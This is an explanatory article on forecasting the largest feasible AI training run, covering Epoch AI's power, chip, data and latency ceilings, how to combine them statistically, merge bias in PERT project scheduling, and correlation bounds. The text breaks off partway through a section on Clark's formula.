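# Combining uncertain ceilings when forecasting the largest feasible AI training run

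## What limits the largest AI training run, and where does the 2030 figure come from?

A training run is the computation that turns a large body of data into an AI model. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During the run, chips process text in short pieces called tokens, compare the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to improve later predictions. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 chips for 72 days.

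More computation has tended to yield more capable models, so forecasters want to know how large a training run could be by a given year. They usually estimate the largest run that each input, such as power or chips, would allow, and take the lowest estimate as the limit. The best-known calculation of this kind comes from *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI. They looked at power, chips, data and latency (the delay in passing results between chips) and concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That figure comes from four ranges, the narrowest spanning a factor of about 30 and the widest a factor of more than 3,000.

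### Counting operations

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The notation 2e29 means 2 followed by 29 zeros. (FLOP/s, with the stroke, is a speed: operations per second.)

The size of a training run in FLOP, C, depends on the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens it is trained on, D. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A backward pass then works out how to change the parameters, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, count twice as many operations for it. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or C = 6ND. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 4e25 FLOP.

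Since 2024, it has become less clear which computation to count as part of a training run. Developers now follow the main pass over the data with post-training, which improves skills such as reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites reports that post-training could soon use as much computation as the main pass.

Training runs differ too much in size to show clearly on a linear scale. GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2e21 FLOP and GPT-4 about 2e25, so on a chart where GPT-4's bar was one metre high, GPT-2's would be a tenth of a millimetre. A logarithmic scale gives the same space to each tenfold increase, called an order of magnitude. GPT-4 is four orders of magnitude above GPT-2, and a run of 2e29 FLOP would be four above GPT-4. Growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line on this scale, with 4x a year being a rise of about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year.

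The second reason for using a log scale matters more for what follows. A forecast of run size is a product of several uncertain inputs, so errors in those inputs multiply. Someone who overestimates each of four inputs by a factor of two ends up 16 times too high. It is therefore natural to measure errors as factors, and a log scale shows equal factors as equal distances.

### Ceilings and percentiles

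A ceiling is the largest training run that one input would allow if nothing else limited it. Suppose a developer has enough chips for a run of 8e27 FLOP but only enough power for one of 3e27. Power is then the binding ceiling, meaning the lowest one, and buying more chips would not allow a larger run.

Forecasters don't know the ceilings exactly. Suppose a forecaster writes down 1,000 equally likely scenarios for the power ceiling and sorts them from lowest to highest. The 100th is the 10th percentile, the 500th is roughly the median, which the true ceiling has an even chance of exceeding, and the 900th is the 90th percentile. If these are 1e27, 1e28 and 1e29, the forecaster's 80% interval runs from 1e27 to 1e29. A good forecaster's 80% intervals should miss the true value one time in five, with half of the misses below the interval and half above.

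In this example the median is exactly halfway along the interval on a log scale, because it is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top. On an ordinary scale the halfway point would be about 5e28, five times the median. Unlike averages, percentiles pick out the same point in the distribution on either scale, because sorting scenarios by FLOP or by the logarithm of FLOP gives the same order. This is one reason to work with medians here.

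The 80% intervals throughout Epoch AI's 2024 report reflect its forecasters' judgement. They chose the ranges for the inputs from the evidence they could find and from what they call "our own guesses and intuitions", then used a computer to draw many random sets of inputs and calculate the run size for each.

### Power

The power estimate starts from all US data centres, which in 2024 could draw about 40 gigawatts (GW) at their peak. Epoch AI judged growth of 10% to 30% a year achievable. At its central rate of 15%, capacity reaches about 90 GW in 2030. Web services and other non-AI computing, growing at 8% a year, would need around 60 GW of that, leaving about 30 GW for AI.

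A single developer would get only part of the 30 GW. Google appeared to hold about a third of the world's AI chips, so the forecasters assumed that the leading company in 2030 would have a third of the power. They also assumed that it would use 80% of its share for one large run, which comes to 26% of the total, or about 8 GW.

The 30 GW for AI is the difference between two larger numbers, so a modest change in either one changes it a lot. If overall growth were 10% instead of 15%, the same arithmetic would leave about 12 GW for AI; at 20%, it would leave about 60 GW. (Both figures are approximations reworked from Epoch's inputs, not Epoch's own results.) This sensitivity makes it less surprising that the full calculation gave a range of 2 to 45 GW for one developer.

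The total FLOP in a training run is the power supply in watts multiplied by the peak operations per second per watt, the fraction of peak speed that real runs achieve, and the length of the run in seconds. The estimate starts from Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in wide use at the time. With its share of cooling and supporting equipment, an H100 draws about 1,700 watts. It performs up to 2e15 operations per second, or 1.2e12 per watt, in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that Epoch expected to become standard. Chips in 2030 should perform four times as many operations per watt. At 40% of peak speed, 8 GW running for six months would then yield about 2.4e29 FLOP.

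A six-month training run is one choice within Epoch's range of two to nine months. Developers could let a run go on for years, but chips and methods improve so quickly that the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

When all these inputs vary, the power ceiling has an 80% interval of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. A single campus would probably have between 1 and 5 GW, enough for 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, so a developer would have to spread one run over data centres in several regions to reach most of the upper part of the interval. Epoch AI thought the links between sites were a smaller problem than the power supply.

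The word "ceiling" slightly overstates how firm this limit is. The calculation assumes that supply grows no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, but a developer willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get more. Epoch estimated that power infrastructure would cost only about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. More money would not remove every obstacle, since new transmission lines take around ten years and the average wait for a grid connection in the United States had reached five. The forecasters could not tell how much more power an all-out effort would secure, and left it out.

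### Chips

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were expected to limit the supply of AI chips more than production of the silicon itself. Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory, and high-bandwidth memory is the fast, expensive type of memory these chips use. The two million H100s projected for 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant silicon production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

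Chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory were both growing quickly. TSMC expected to increase its packaging from about 14,000 or 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to more than 33,000 a month at the end of 2024, and planned 60% annual growth through 2026. Forecasts put growth in high-bandwidth memory at 45% to 60% a year. Epoch AI used such figures to project that output of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year through 2030, with each generation faster than the last. Chips also accumulate, so a training run in 2030 can use those made in earlier years.

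The forecasters then estimated how many of the world's chips a single training run could use. A leading developer might own 10% to 40% of the stock and use about 80% of its chips for training. The median estimate for one run was 100 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the speed of the newer, faster chips), enough for 9e29 FLOP. The 80% interval was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

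The original uses the figure of 100 million H100-equivalents in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the projection just described, it is the number available to a single run. Elsewhere, Epoch worked backwards from its headline run of 2e29, which needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. It assumed that one developer could get at most a fifth of world production, so 100 million is the number the whole world must make. The headline run is therefore much smaller than the median chip supply would allow.

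### Data

The data limit depends on how many useful tokens exist. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed, though the figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. Developers discard much of this text because its quality is poor, but they can train on the rest several times. In the central estimate, these two adjustments cancel out.

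Images and video add to the stock, but how much depends on how many tokens of text they are counted as. The internet holds something like 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. But Epoch considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens defensible, and called its own figure "an extremely rough guess". The resulting total is an estimate of "effective" tokens, which combines text with the text equivalent of everything else.

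Tokens alone do not determine a run size, since one could train a small model or a huge one on the same data. The missing piece is a finding from 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it: for a given amount of computation, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter. So D = 20N. Put that into C = 6ND and the number of parameters drops out:

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

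The 500 trillion tokens of web text would support a run of 7.5e28 FLOP. Epoch's 80% interval for all data, 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion effective tokens, gives 6e28 to 2e32. (Its text also has a slightly lower pair, 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion, which does not quite reproduce those limits.)

Data has by far the widest interval because its uncertainty is squared. The number of tokens is uncertain by a factor of about 50, similar to the uncertainty about chips, and squaring that gives a factor of roughly 2,600.

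This ceiling is also flexible. A developer short of data could train a larger model than the 20-to-1 rule recommends and accept less improvement for the computation used. Models can also generate training data for other models. Epoch AI thought this synthetic data might greatly extend the supply, but it found the evidence mixed and left synthetic data out of its estimate.

### Latency

Latency limits a training run no matter how many chips it uses. Training proceeds in batches of tokens. Chips can process the tokens within a batch in parallel, but the model must finish updating on one batch before it starts the next. Within each batch, the layers must also run one after another. A run therefore lasts at least as long as the minimum time per layer and batch, multiplied by the number of layers and the number of batches.

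Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of a 120-layer model whose chips must exchange results twice per layer on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass. If each exchange takes at least 9 microseconds, a batch takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. Three months is therefore enough time for about 1.8 billion batches. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can train on about 7e15 tokens, which is enough for nearly 400 trillion parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The run would take about 2e31 FLOP.

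Larger batches would raise the limit, but past a certain batch size each extra token improves the model less. How that threshold grows with model size is not well understood. Epoch AI put the latency ceiling at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, assuming that the threshold grows as the cube root of the number of parameters and using more realistic delays between distant chips.

The latency ceiling is a hard limit, but training becomes inefficient well before a run reaches it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, whose model underlies the latency estimate, found that with 2024 technology and a three-month run, chips begin to spend much of their time waiting for data once the run passes about 1e28 FLOP, a twentieth of the headline figure. Epoch's latency ceiling leaves out this loss of efficiency, although Epoch acknowledged in a note to the 2024 report that slow memory access would probably limit training before latency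 did on the hardware of the day. A run of 2e29 FLOP would still be possible, but it would need more chips and power. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also calculated that specialised high-speed connections already on sale would move the onset of the loss to around 1e30 FLOP, so the omission may not affect the headline figure much.

### Four ceilings and one number

| Ceiling | 10th percentile (FLOP) | Median (FLOP) | 90th percentile (FLOP) | Width of 80% interval (orders of magnitude) |
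|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 | about 2e29 | 2e30 | 2.0 |
| Chips | 1e29 | 9e29 | 5e30 | 1.7 |
| Data | 6e28 | about 1.6e30 (inferred) | 2e32 | 3.5 |
| Latency | 3e30 | about 2e31 (inferred) | 1e32 | 1.5 |

The medians are not equally reliable. Epoch AI states the chip median directly. The power median is the midpoint of its interval on a log scale, and it agrees with the 2.4e29 FLOP calculated above from 8 GW. The data and latency medians are GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP multiplied by the reported multiples of about 80,000 and 1,000,000, respectively.

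The inferred medians for data and latency can be cross-checked. Epoch expected the stock of web text to grow by half by 2030 and thought that pictures, sound and video might triple the usable data. Starting from 500 trillion tokens, that gives 2.25 quadrillion tokens, or 1.5e30 FLOP by the formula, which is very near the inferred data median. The log-scale midpoint of the latency interval, 1.7e31 FLOP, is also close to the inferred latency median. The data median is noticeably below the log-scale midpoint of its interval, 3.5e30 FLOP, so the uncertainty about data extends further upward than downward.

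Epoch combined these four ceilings in a simulation to get its headline figure of 2e29 FLOP. It is unclear how confident Epoch was in this figure, because the 2024 report variously describes runs of this size as "likely" feasible, "very likely possible", and simply feasible. If 2e29 were the median of the combined forecast, a run of that size would have a 50% chance of being feasible, which is too low to call "very likely".

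The figure also matched the historical trend, which Epoch had set out to test by asking whether it could last until 2030. The largest runs by August 2024 had used about 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of growth at 4x a year multiply that by 4,096, which gives 2e29. This agreement makes it easy to confuse what developers will do if they carry on as before with what supplies will let them do, but the two can diverge. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth since 2020 at 5x a year for leading language models, and six years at that rate from the same starting point would lead to 8e29. *AI in 2030* extrapolated to about 1e29. Neither revision of the trend is evidence about how much power or chip packaging will be available.

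Epoch AI did not model whether anyone would pay for such a run. It estimated that the chips and other hardware for a three-month run of 2e29 would cost around $200 billion and briefly discussed why investors might think that worthwhile, but said a full analysis was beyond its scope. The 2024 forecast therefore estimates how large a run the physical inputs would probably allow if developers were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

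Epoch's headline figure of 2e29 is also, to one significant digit, the median of the power ceiling alone, as though possible shortages of chips or data had not lowered the forecast at all.

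## Why is the lowest of several uncertain ceilings lower than the lowest median?

A run has to fit under all four ceilings at once, which should pull the forecast below the median for the power ceiling. Similarly, the roll of one die averages 3.5, but the lower of two rolls averages about 2.53.

To see where the loss comes from, count the 36 equally likely rolls. The lower die shows a 6 only when both dice do, which is one roll in 36. It shows a 1 whenever either die does, which is 11 rolls. The values 2, 3, 4 and 5 come up in 9, 7, 5 and 3 rolls, so the average is

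(1×11 + 2×9 + 3×7 + 4×5 + 5×3 + 6×1) / 36 = 91/36 ≈ 2.53

The result is high only when both dice are high. Adding more dice lowers the average further, to about 2.04 for the lowest of three and 1.76 for the lowest of four. Predicting 3.5 for the lowest of four dice, because each die averages 3.5, would give about twice the correct average.

### The product rule

Ceilings can take any value, so we can't list every combination as we can with dice. It is easier to calculate the chance that the minimum exceeds a given number. The lower of two dice exceeds 4 only if both dice do. Each die has a 1/3 chance of exceeding 4, and the rolls are independent, so the chance that both do is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

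Ceilings work the same way. Call them X1, X2 and so on up to Xn, and call the lowest of them M. M is above some size x exactly when every ceiling is above x. If the ceilings are independent, meaning that learning the value of one tells you nothing about the others, the separate probabilities multiply:

P(M > x) = P(X1 > x) × P(X2 > x) × … × P(Xn > x)

Each factor in the product is at most 1, so adding another ceiling can only lower the chance that a run is feasible or leave it unchanged. If each of four independent ceilings has an 80% chance of allowing a run, the chance that all four allow it is only 41%.

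When all the ceilings have the same distribution, the rule also gives the median of the minimum. It is the size that each ceiling exceeds with probability p, where pⁿ = 1/2 for n ceilings. With two ceilings, p is 71%, so the median of the minimum is at the 29th percentile of each ceiling's distribution. With four, p is 84%, which puts it at the 16th percentile.

### Two inequalities

The product rule needs independence. The more basic claim, that the median of the minimum never exceeds the lowest median, does not.

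Take 1,000 equally likely scenarios and suppose power has the lowest median, 2e29 FLOP. Power is above 2e29 in 500 of the scenarios. The lowest ceiling can't be above 2e29 in any of the other 500, because power itself is too low there. So the lowest ceiling exceeds 2e29 in at most 500 scenarios, and its median is 2e29 or less. In symbols, if m is the lowest median and X1 the ceiling it belongs to,

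P(M > m) ≤ P(X1 > m) = 1/2

The two medians are equal only if chips, data and latency are all sufficient in essentially every scenario where power is. That could happen because the other ceilings are certain to be high, or because they always rise and fall with power. Otherwise, another ceiling rules out some of the 500 promising scenarios, and the median of the minimum is strictly lower. The same argument applies to other percentiles, so the 10th percentile of the minimum cannot exceed the lowest 10th percentile of the individual ceilings, and the 90th cannot exceed the lowest 90th.

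A similar inequality holds for averages. In each scenario, the lowest ceiling is no higher than the power ceiling, so its average over all scenarios (the expected minimum) is no higher than the average power ceiling. The same is true for chips, data and latency, so the expected minimum never exceeds the lowest of the four averages.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For any concave function, meaning one whose graph never bends upward, averaging the inputs and then applying the function gives a result at least as high as applying the function first and then averaging. The minimum is concave. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, power allows 1e29 FLOP and chips allow 3e29. In the other, the numbers are swapped. The limit is 1e29 in both. But a forecaster who averaged each ceiling first would get 2e29 for both power and chips, and would forecast a limit of 2e29, which is impossible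 in both scenarios.

The ceilings' averages alone don't determine how far the expected minimum falls below the lowest average. *Optimal moment inequalities for order statistics from nonnegative random variables* (Papadatos, 2018) proves that for independent quantities that are never negative, the lowest average is the best upper bound on the expected minimum that can be derived from the averages. The expected minimum equals that bound when, for example, there is no uncertainty. The gap depends on how widely the ceilings vary and how much their ranges overlap.

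### The four ceilings together

To apply the product rule to Epoch AI's ceilings, we need the chance that each one exceeds any given size, but Epoch's ranges give only the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile for each ceiling. The calculation below fills the gaps with normal (bell-shaped) curves. It works in powers of ten and fits a separate half-curve on each side of each median, so that the result passes through all three points. The results are approximations based on Epoch's ranges, not figures that Epoch published, and they assume that the ceilings are independent.

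The chip ceiling has a median of 9e29 FLOP and a 10th percentile of 1e29. Their base-10 logarithms are 29.95 and 29.00, a gap of 0.95. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so one standard deviation on the lower side is 0.95/1.28, or about 0.74. The headline run of 2e29 FLOP has a logarithm of 29.30, which is 0.65, or 0.88 standard deviations, below the chip median. A normal distribution has 19% of its probability below that point, so the probability that chips allow the run is 0.81.

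The same steps give 0.79 for data. For power the answer is 0.50, since 2e29 is its median. Latency stands in the way in only about one scenario in a thousand. Multiplying,

0.50 × 0.81 × 0.79 × 1.00 ≈ 0.32

The headline run has about a one-in-three chance of fitting under all four ceilings. Half of all scenarios have too little power for it, and more than a third of the rest have too few chips or too little data.

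| Run size (FLOP) | Power allows it | Chips allow it | Data allow it | Latency allows it | All four allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 5e28 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 1e29 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2e29 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 6e29 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 2e30 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

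The chance that at least one ceiling is below a given level reaches one half at about 1.0e29 FLOP, so the median of the lowest ceiling is half the lowest individual median. Joining the published percentiles with straight lines instead of using normal curves would give about 9e28 FLOP, so the result doesn't depend much on that choice.

The 80% interval for the minimum runs from about 1.3e28 to 6e29. Compared with the interval for power alone, the bottom is lower by a factor of 1.5 and the top by a factor of more than 3, so the width shrinks from 2.0 to 1.7 orders of magnitude. The top falls further because a very large run is possible only if all four ceilings are high enough. Power alone would allow a run of 2e30 one time in ten, but all four ceilings together would allow it about one time in a hundred.

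With power as the only ceiling, the median largest feasible training run is 2e29 FLOP. Adding the chip ceiling lowers the median to 1.4e29, and adding the data ceiling lowers it to 1.0e29. Adding the latency ceiling makes no visible difference.

Data matter about as much as chips, even though the median data ceiling is nearly twice as high, because only the low end of each range counts for a run of 1e29. The data range reaches further down, to 6e28 at the 10th percentile against 1e29 for chips. Its high end, which makes it so wide, has no effect on the median of the minimum. If Epoch had put the 90th percentile at 2e35 instead of 2e32, that median would still be 1.0e29.

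The reduction comes entirely from uncertainty. If each ceiling were known to equal its median, the limit would be the lowest median, 2e29. If the medians stayed the same but every interval were half as wide in orders of magnitude, the median of the minimum would be about 1.8e29. If the four ceilings were independent and all had the same distribution as power, the median of the minimum would be about 3.3e28, a sixth of the lowest median.

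If training runs grow 4x a year, a factor of two shifts the forecast date by only six months, and it is small next to the uncertainty in any of the ceilings. It matters more for estimates of likelihood. A run that has an even chance of being feasible when only power is considered has odds of about two to one against it when chips and data are considered too.

### Averages in FLOP and on the log scale

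One inequality compares the median of the minimum with the lowest median, and the other compares the average of the minimum with the lowest average. Neither implies that the expected minimum is lower than the lowest median, though people sometimes say it must be. In this example, it is lower on the log scale but not in FLOP.

The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the exponents and converting back. For the lowest of the four ceilings, it is about 9e28 FLOP, less than half the power median of 2e29. It had to be below the power median because the inequality for averages applies to exponents as well as to FLOP, and the fitted power distribution is symmetric on the log scale, so its geometric mean equals its median.

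The mean of the lowest ceiling is about 2.5e29 FLOP, which is higher than both the lowest median and the headline figure. A few scenarios with very high ceilings raise the mean, with the top tenth of scenarios contributing about half of the total. So the lowest ceiling has only about a 27% chance of exceeding its own mean, just as most people in a country can earn less than the average income.

This is consistent with Jensen's inequality because the averages of the separate ceilings are higher still. The lowest of them, for power, is about 1.0e30 FLOP, five times the power median. Taking the minimum lowers the average by a factor of four and the median by a factor of two.

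Averages in FLOP are also fragile. The fitted data ceiling has an average of around 2e33, ten times its own 90th percentile. That average is too unreliable to use, because it depends almost entirely on the curve's shape beyond the 90th percentile, which Epoch's range doesn't cover. The average of the minimum is much less sensitive to the tails, since an enormous supply of data raises the minimum only if power, chips and latency also permit an enormous run. More generally, Papadatos shows that for four independent ceilings, the average of the minimum's fourth power can't exceed the product of the four separate averages. Even so, the minimum's average of 2.5e29 depends more on the tails than its median of 1.0e29 does.

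### Merge bias in project scheduling

Project planners met the same problem in the 1950s, the other way up. When several strands of work have to finish before a project can, its length is the longest of several uncertain durations. The average of the longest is at least as high as the highest average, so a planner who looks only at the strand with the highest average will tend to promise too early a date. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT*, explains it to engineering students with dice: one strand that takes a die roll's worth of days averages 3.5 days, but two in parallel take longer than that on average. (The higher of two dice averages 4.47.)

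PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, is the planning method that made this mistake famous. A team from the US Navy and the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton developed it for the Polaris missile programme and published it in 1959. A planner gives three durations for each activity: optimistic (O), most likely (L) and pessimistic (P). PERT turns these into an average duration, (O + 4L + P)/6. The planner then finds the chain of activities with the longest total duration, known as the critical path, and uses that total as the expected length of the whole project. This estimate leaves out every other chain, even one that is only a day shorter and far more uncertain.

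PERT's inventors knew about the flaw. Ballesteros-Pérez, Larsen and González-Cruz, in *Do projects really end late?*, quote the 1959 paper as admitting that its expected times were "always too small". A footnote promised further work by C. E. Clark, a member of the team, who published a better approximation in 1961. Baker and Trietsch (2019) write in *Research Notes for Chapter 16* that it attracted little attention for a long time. They think the team took shortcuts because time was short and never meant them to become standard.

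The US Air Force, whose PERT forecasts kept erring in the same direction, commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, MacCrimmon and Ryavec found in that study that PERT's average was too optimistic unless one path was clearly longer than all the others, and that PERT overstated the spread of possible completion times. Similarly, the minimum of the four ceilings has a narrower interval than power alone.

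Estimates of the error vary widely. Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, report that MacCrimmon and Ryavec put it at up to 33% in extreme cases and below 5% or 10% in realistic ones. They also cite an example by Hartley and Wortham in which the estimate was too low by 172%. An estimated duration can't be too low by more than 100% of the true value, so this presumably means that the true average was 2.7 times the estimate. The factor of two for the training ceilings is large compared with the realistic cases, but the uncertainty is also larger. The top of the power interval is 100 times the bottom, and few planners would give an activity a pessimistic duration 100 times its optimistic one.

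Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, works through a project with three identical parallel paths of five activities each. Adding up the most likely durations along one path gives 17 days, but the true average for a path is 21 days because activities can overrun by more than they can finish early. PERT correctly gives 21 days for each path, but it also gives 21 days for the whole project. Hulett simulated the project 5,000 times and got an average of 24 days. Each path had about a 45% chance of finishing within 21 days, so the chance that all three would was about 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45, or 9%, close to the 10% or so in the simulation. The increase from 21 to 24 days is merge bias, the planners' name for the delay that arises where paths meet. The increase from 17 to 21 days would occur even with a single path.

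The bias can be much larger in real projects. In *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* (1966), A. R. Klingel examined an actual project network and found that the PERT calculation leads the manager to think the chances of finishing on time are very good when they are very poor. Klingel traced such large errors to networks with several parallel paths of similar average length and large variances. Epoch's ceilings easily have large enough variances, but their medians are only partly similar, since the chip median is more than four times the power median and the latency median is about a hundred times the power median. The median of the minimum therefore falls to 1.0e29, not to the 3.3e28 that four identical ceilings would give.

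Fifteen years after Klingel, Schonberger complained in *Why Projects Are “Always” Late* (1981) that practising managers had mostly not taken up the lesson, although researchers who simulated projects knew it well.

Official guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, now tells agencies to check for merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* uses the example of a building that must have both an electrical test and a plumbing test to be complete. Each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is 36%. There is a 24% chance that only the electrical test is late, a 24% chance that only the plumbing test is, and a 16% chance that both are. A third test with the same odds would cut the chance of finishing on time to 22%.

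GAO also describes the schedule for the third National Security Cutter, a Coast Guard ship. In February 2011 it had 3,920 activities left, and 57 of them fed directly into preliminary delivery, the milestone that most worried the builder, Northrop Grumman. That milestone was already five days behind. A programme review two months earlier had listed a single risk, and nobody had simulated the schedule because the contract did not require it. GAO gives no probability for the milestone, but if each of the 57 activities had a 99% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the product rule gives a 56% chance that all of them would. At 95% each, the chance would be about 5%.

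Allowing for merge bias does not make a forecast reliable if its input ranges are wrong. In *PERT 21*, Trietsch and Baker (2011) compared estimated and actual activity times in a family of nine real projects. They added up the activity times in each project as if the activities had been done one after another, which excluded merge bias. Eight of the nine projects would still have missed a deadline that PERT gave a 90% chance of meeting, mainly because the original estimates were too optimistic.

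For the training ceilings, the error could well be in the other direction. Sevilla and colleagues call their supply estimates conservative, and if the ranges are too low, the combined figure of 1.0e29 is too low as well.

Trietsch and Baker found a different fault in a second family of five projects. Three of them took so little or so much time that, under PERT, a total at least that extreme in the same direction had less than a 1% chance. PERT had treated the activities as independent, which lets overruns and savings cancel out, but activities in the same project tended to run fast or slow together.

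## How much does it matter whether the ceilings are correlated?

The combined median of 1.0e29 FLOP rests on the same assumption that PERT made about activities, namely that they are independent. If shortages of power, chips and data tend to happen together, the median should be higher. Without changing any of Epoch AI's ranges, the median of the minimum could be anywhere from about 8e28 to 2e29 FLOP, and the chance that a run of 2e29 is feasible anywhere from about 10% to 50%. (These results, like all those for the ceilings below, are approximations from the curves fitted earlier, not Epoch's figures.)

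### Overlapping shortages

According to the fitted curves, out of 1,000 equally likely scenarios, a run of 2e29 FLOP would have too little power in 500, too few chips in about 190 and too little data in about 210, and latency would rule it out in one. These counts come from the marginal distributions, which are the probabilities for each ceiling taken alone. Dependence, which is any tendency of the ceilings to be high or low together, can change how much the shortages overlap but not the counts.

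If chips and data run short only in scenarios that already lack power, 500 of the 1,000 scenarios succeed. If no two shortages coincide, only about 100 succeed. If the shortages are independent, some coincide, and about 320 scenarios succeed, as calculated earlier.

The two extreme cases are bounds that hold for any kind of dependence. If p1 to pn are the chances that each ceiling separately exceeds some size x, and M is the lowest ceiling, then

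max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(M > x) ≤ min(p1, p2, …, pn)

The upper bound follows from the earlier argument about the lowest median, which works for any run size. The lower bound holds because the chance of at least one shortage can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. At 2e29 FLOP, the lower bound is 0.50 + 0.81 + 0.79 + 1.00 − 3, or 0.10, and the upper bound is 0.50. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) traces the two-event version of these bounds to George Boole in 1854. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter bounds are possible without information about dependence.

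The bounds are close together for small runs, because shortages at that size are so rare that it hardly matters whether they coincide. A run of 1e28 has between a 92% and a 95% chance of being feasible. The range is 41% to 65% at 1e29 and 0% to 27% at 6e29, so the marginal distributions alone can't rule out that a run of that size or larger is impossible.

### From independence to perfect dependence

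Under perfect positive dependence, all the ceilings sit at the same percentile of their distributions. If power is at its 30th percentile, so are chips, data and latency. This gives every run size its highest possible chance of being feasible. In the worked example, power is then the lowest ceiling in almost every scenario, so the forecast for the minimum is the forecast for power. Its median is 2e29 FLOP, the same as Epoch's headline figure, although Sevilla and colleagues assumed only moderate correlations between some of their inputs.

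The table compares this case with three others. In the second row, every pair of ceilings has the same correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow each other.

| Dependence between the ceilings | 10th percentile of the minimum (FLOP) | Median of the minimum (FLOP) | 90th percentile of the minimum (FLOP) | Chance that 2e29 is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect positive | 2e28 | 2e29 | 2e30 | 50% |
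| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 1.5e28 | 1.4e29 | 1.2e30 | 42% |
| Independence | 1.3e28 | 1.0e29 | 6e29 | 32% |
| Lowest possible value at each point | 1.3e28 | 8e28 | 2e29 | 10% |

The last row applies the lower bound to each entry separately, but a single joint distribution could produce the whole row. Any scenario that is short of something for a smaller run is also short of it for a run of 2e29, so if no two shortages coincide at 2e29, none coincide for a smaller run.

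Every percentile rises as positive dependence gets stronger. For normal distributions, this follows from an inequality that David Slepian proved in 1962. If several jointly normal quantities keep their separate distributions while some of the correlations between them rise and none fall, the chance that all of them exceed their thresholds can't go down. The thresholds can differ between quantities, so the result also covers the lopsided curves in this example if correlated normal variables link them. It doesn't hold for joint distributions in general.

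Correlation affects the upper end of the forecast most. The 10th percentile of the minimum is between 1.3e28 and 2e28 FLOP in every row, while the 90th percentile varies by a factor of ten across rows. Correlation therefore matters more for judging whether 1e30 FLOP is out of reach than for setting a safe lower estimate.

On a log scale, a correlation of 0.5 restores about half of what the median loses when the ceilings are independent. At a correlation of 0.8, the median is about 1.8e29 and the chance of reaching 2e29 is 48%, so a moderately strong correlation removes most of the loss.

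Negative correlations can lower the median only a little further. The correlations also can't all be strongly negative. If power tends to be high when chips are low, and chips tend to be high when data are low, then power and data will tend to be high together. If four quantities all have the same correlation with one another, that correlation can't be below −1/3.

### Clark's formula for two ceilings

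With only two ceilings, a formula gives the effect of correlation directly. Charles Clark, the PERT team member who returned to the problem of merging paths, published it in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables* (1961). It applies to two jointly normal quantities with any averages, spreads and correlation, whereas earlier tables covered only independent quantities with the same average and variance.

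When two ceilings tend to move together, the gap between them is smaller on average, which raises the average of the lower one. This is because the lower of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them (for 3 and 7, 5 − 2 = 3). Correlation doesn't change the average sum, so it can change the average minimum only by changing the average gap.

Let the two quantities have averages m1 and m2, standard deviations s1 and s2, and correlation r. Clark's result, which he wrote for the maximum, becomes for the minimum

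t² = s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2

a = (m2 − m1)/t

E[min] = m1·Φ(a) + m2·Φ(−a) − t·φ(a)

Here t is the standard deviation of the difference between the two quantities. Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, which is also the probability that the first quantity is the lower one. φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a. The first two terms average m1 and m2, weighting each by the probability that its quantity is the lower one, and the last term subtracts an amount that grows with t.

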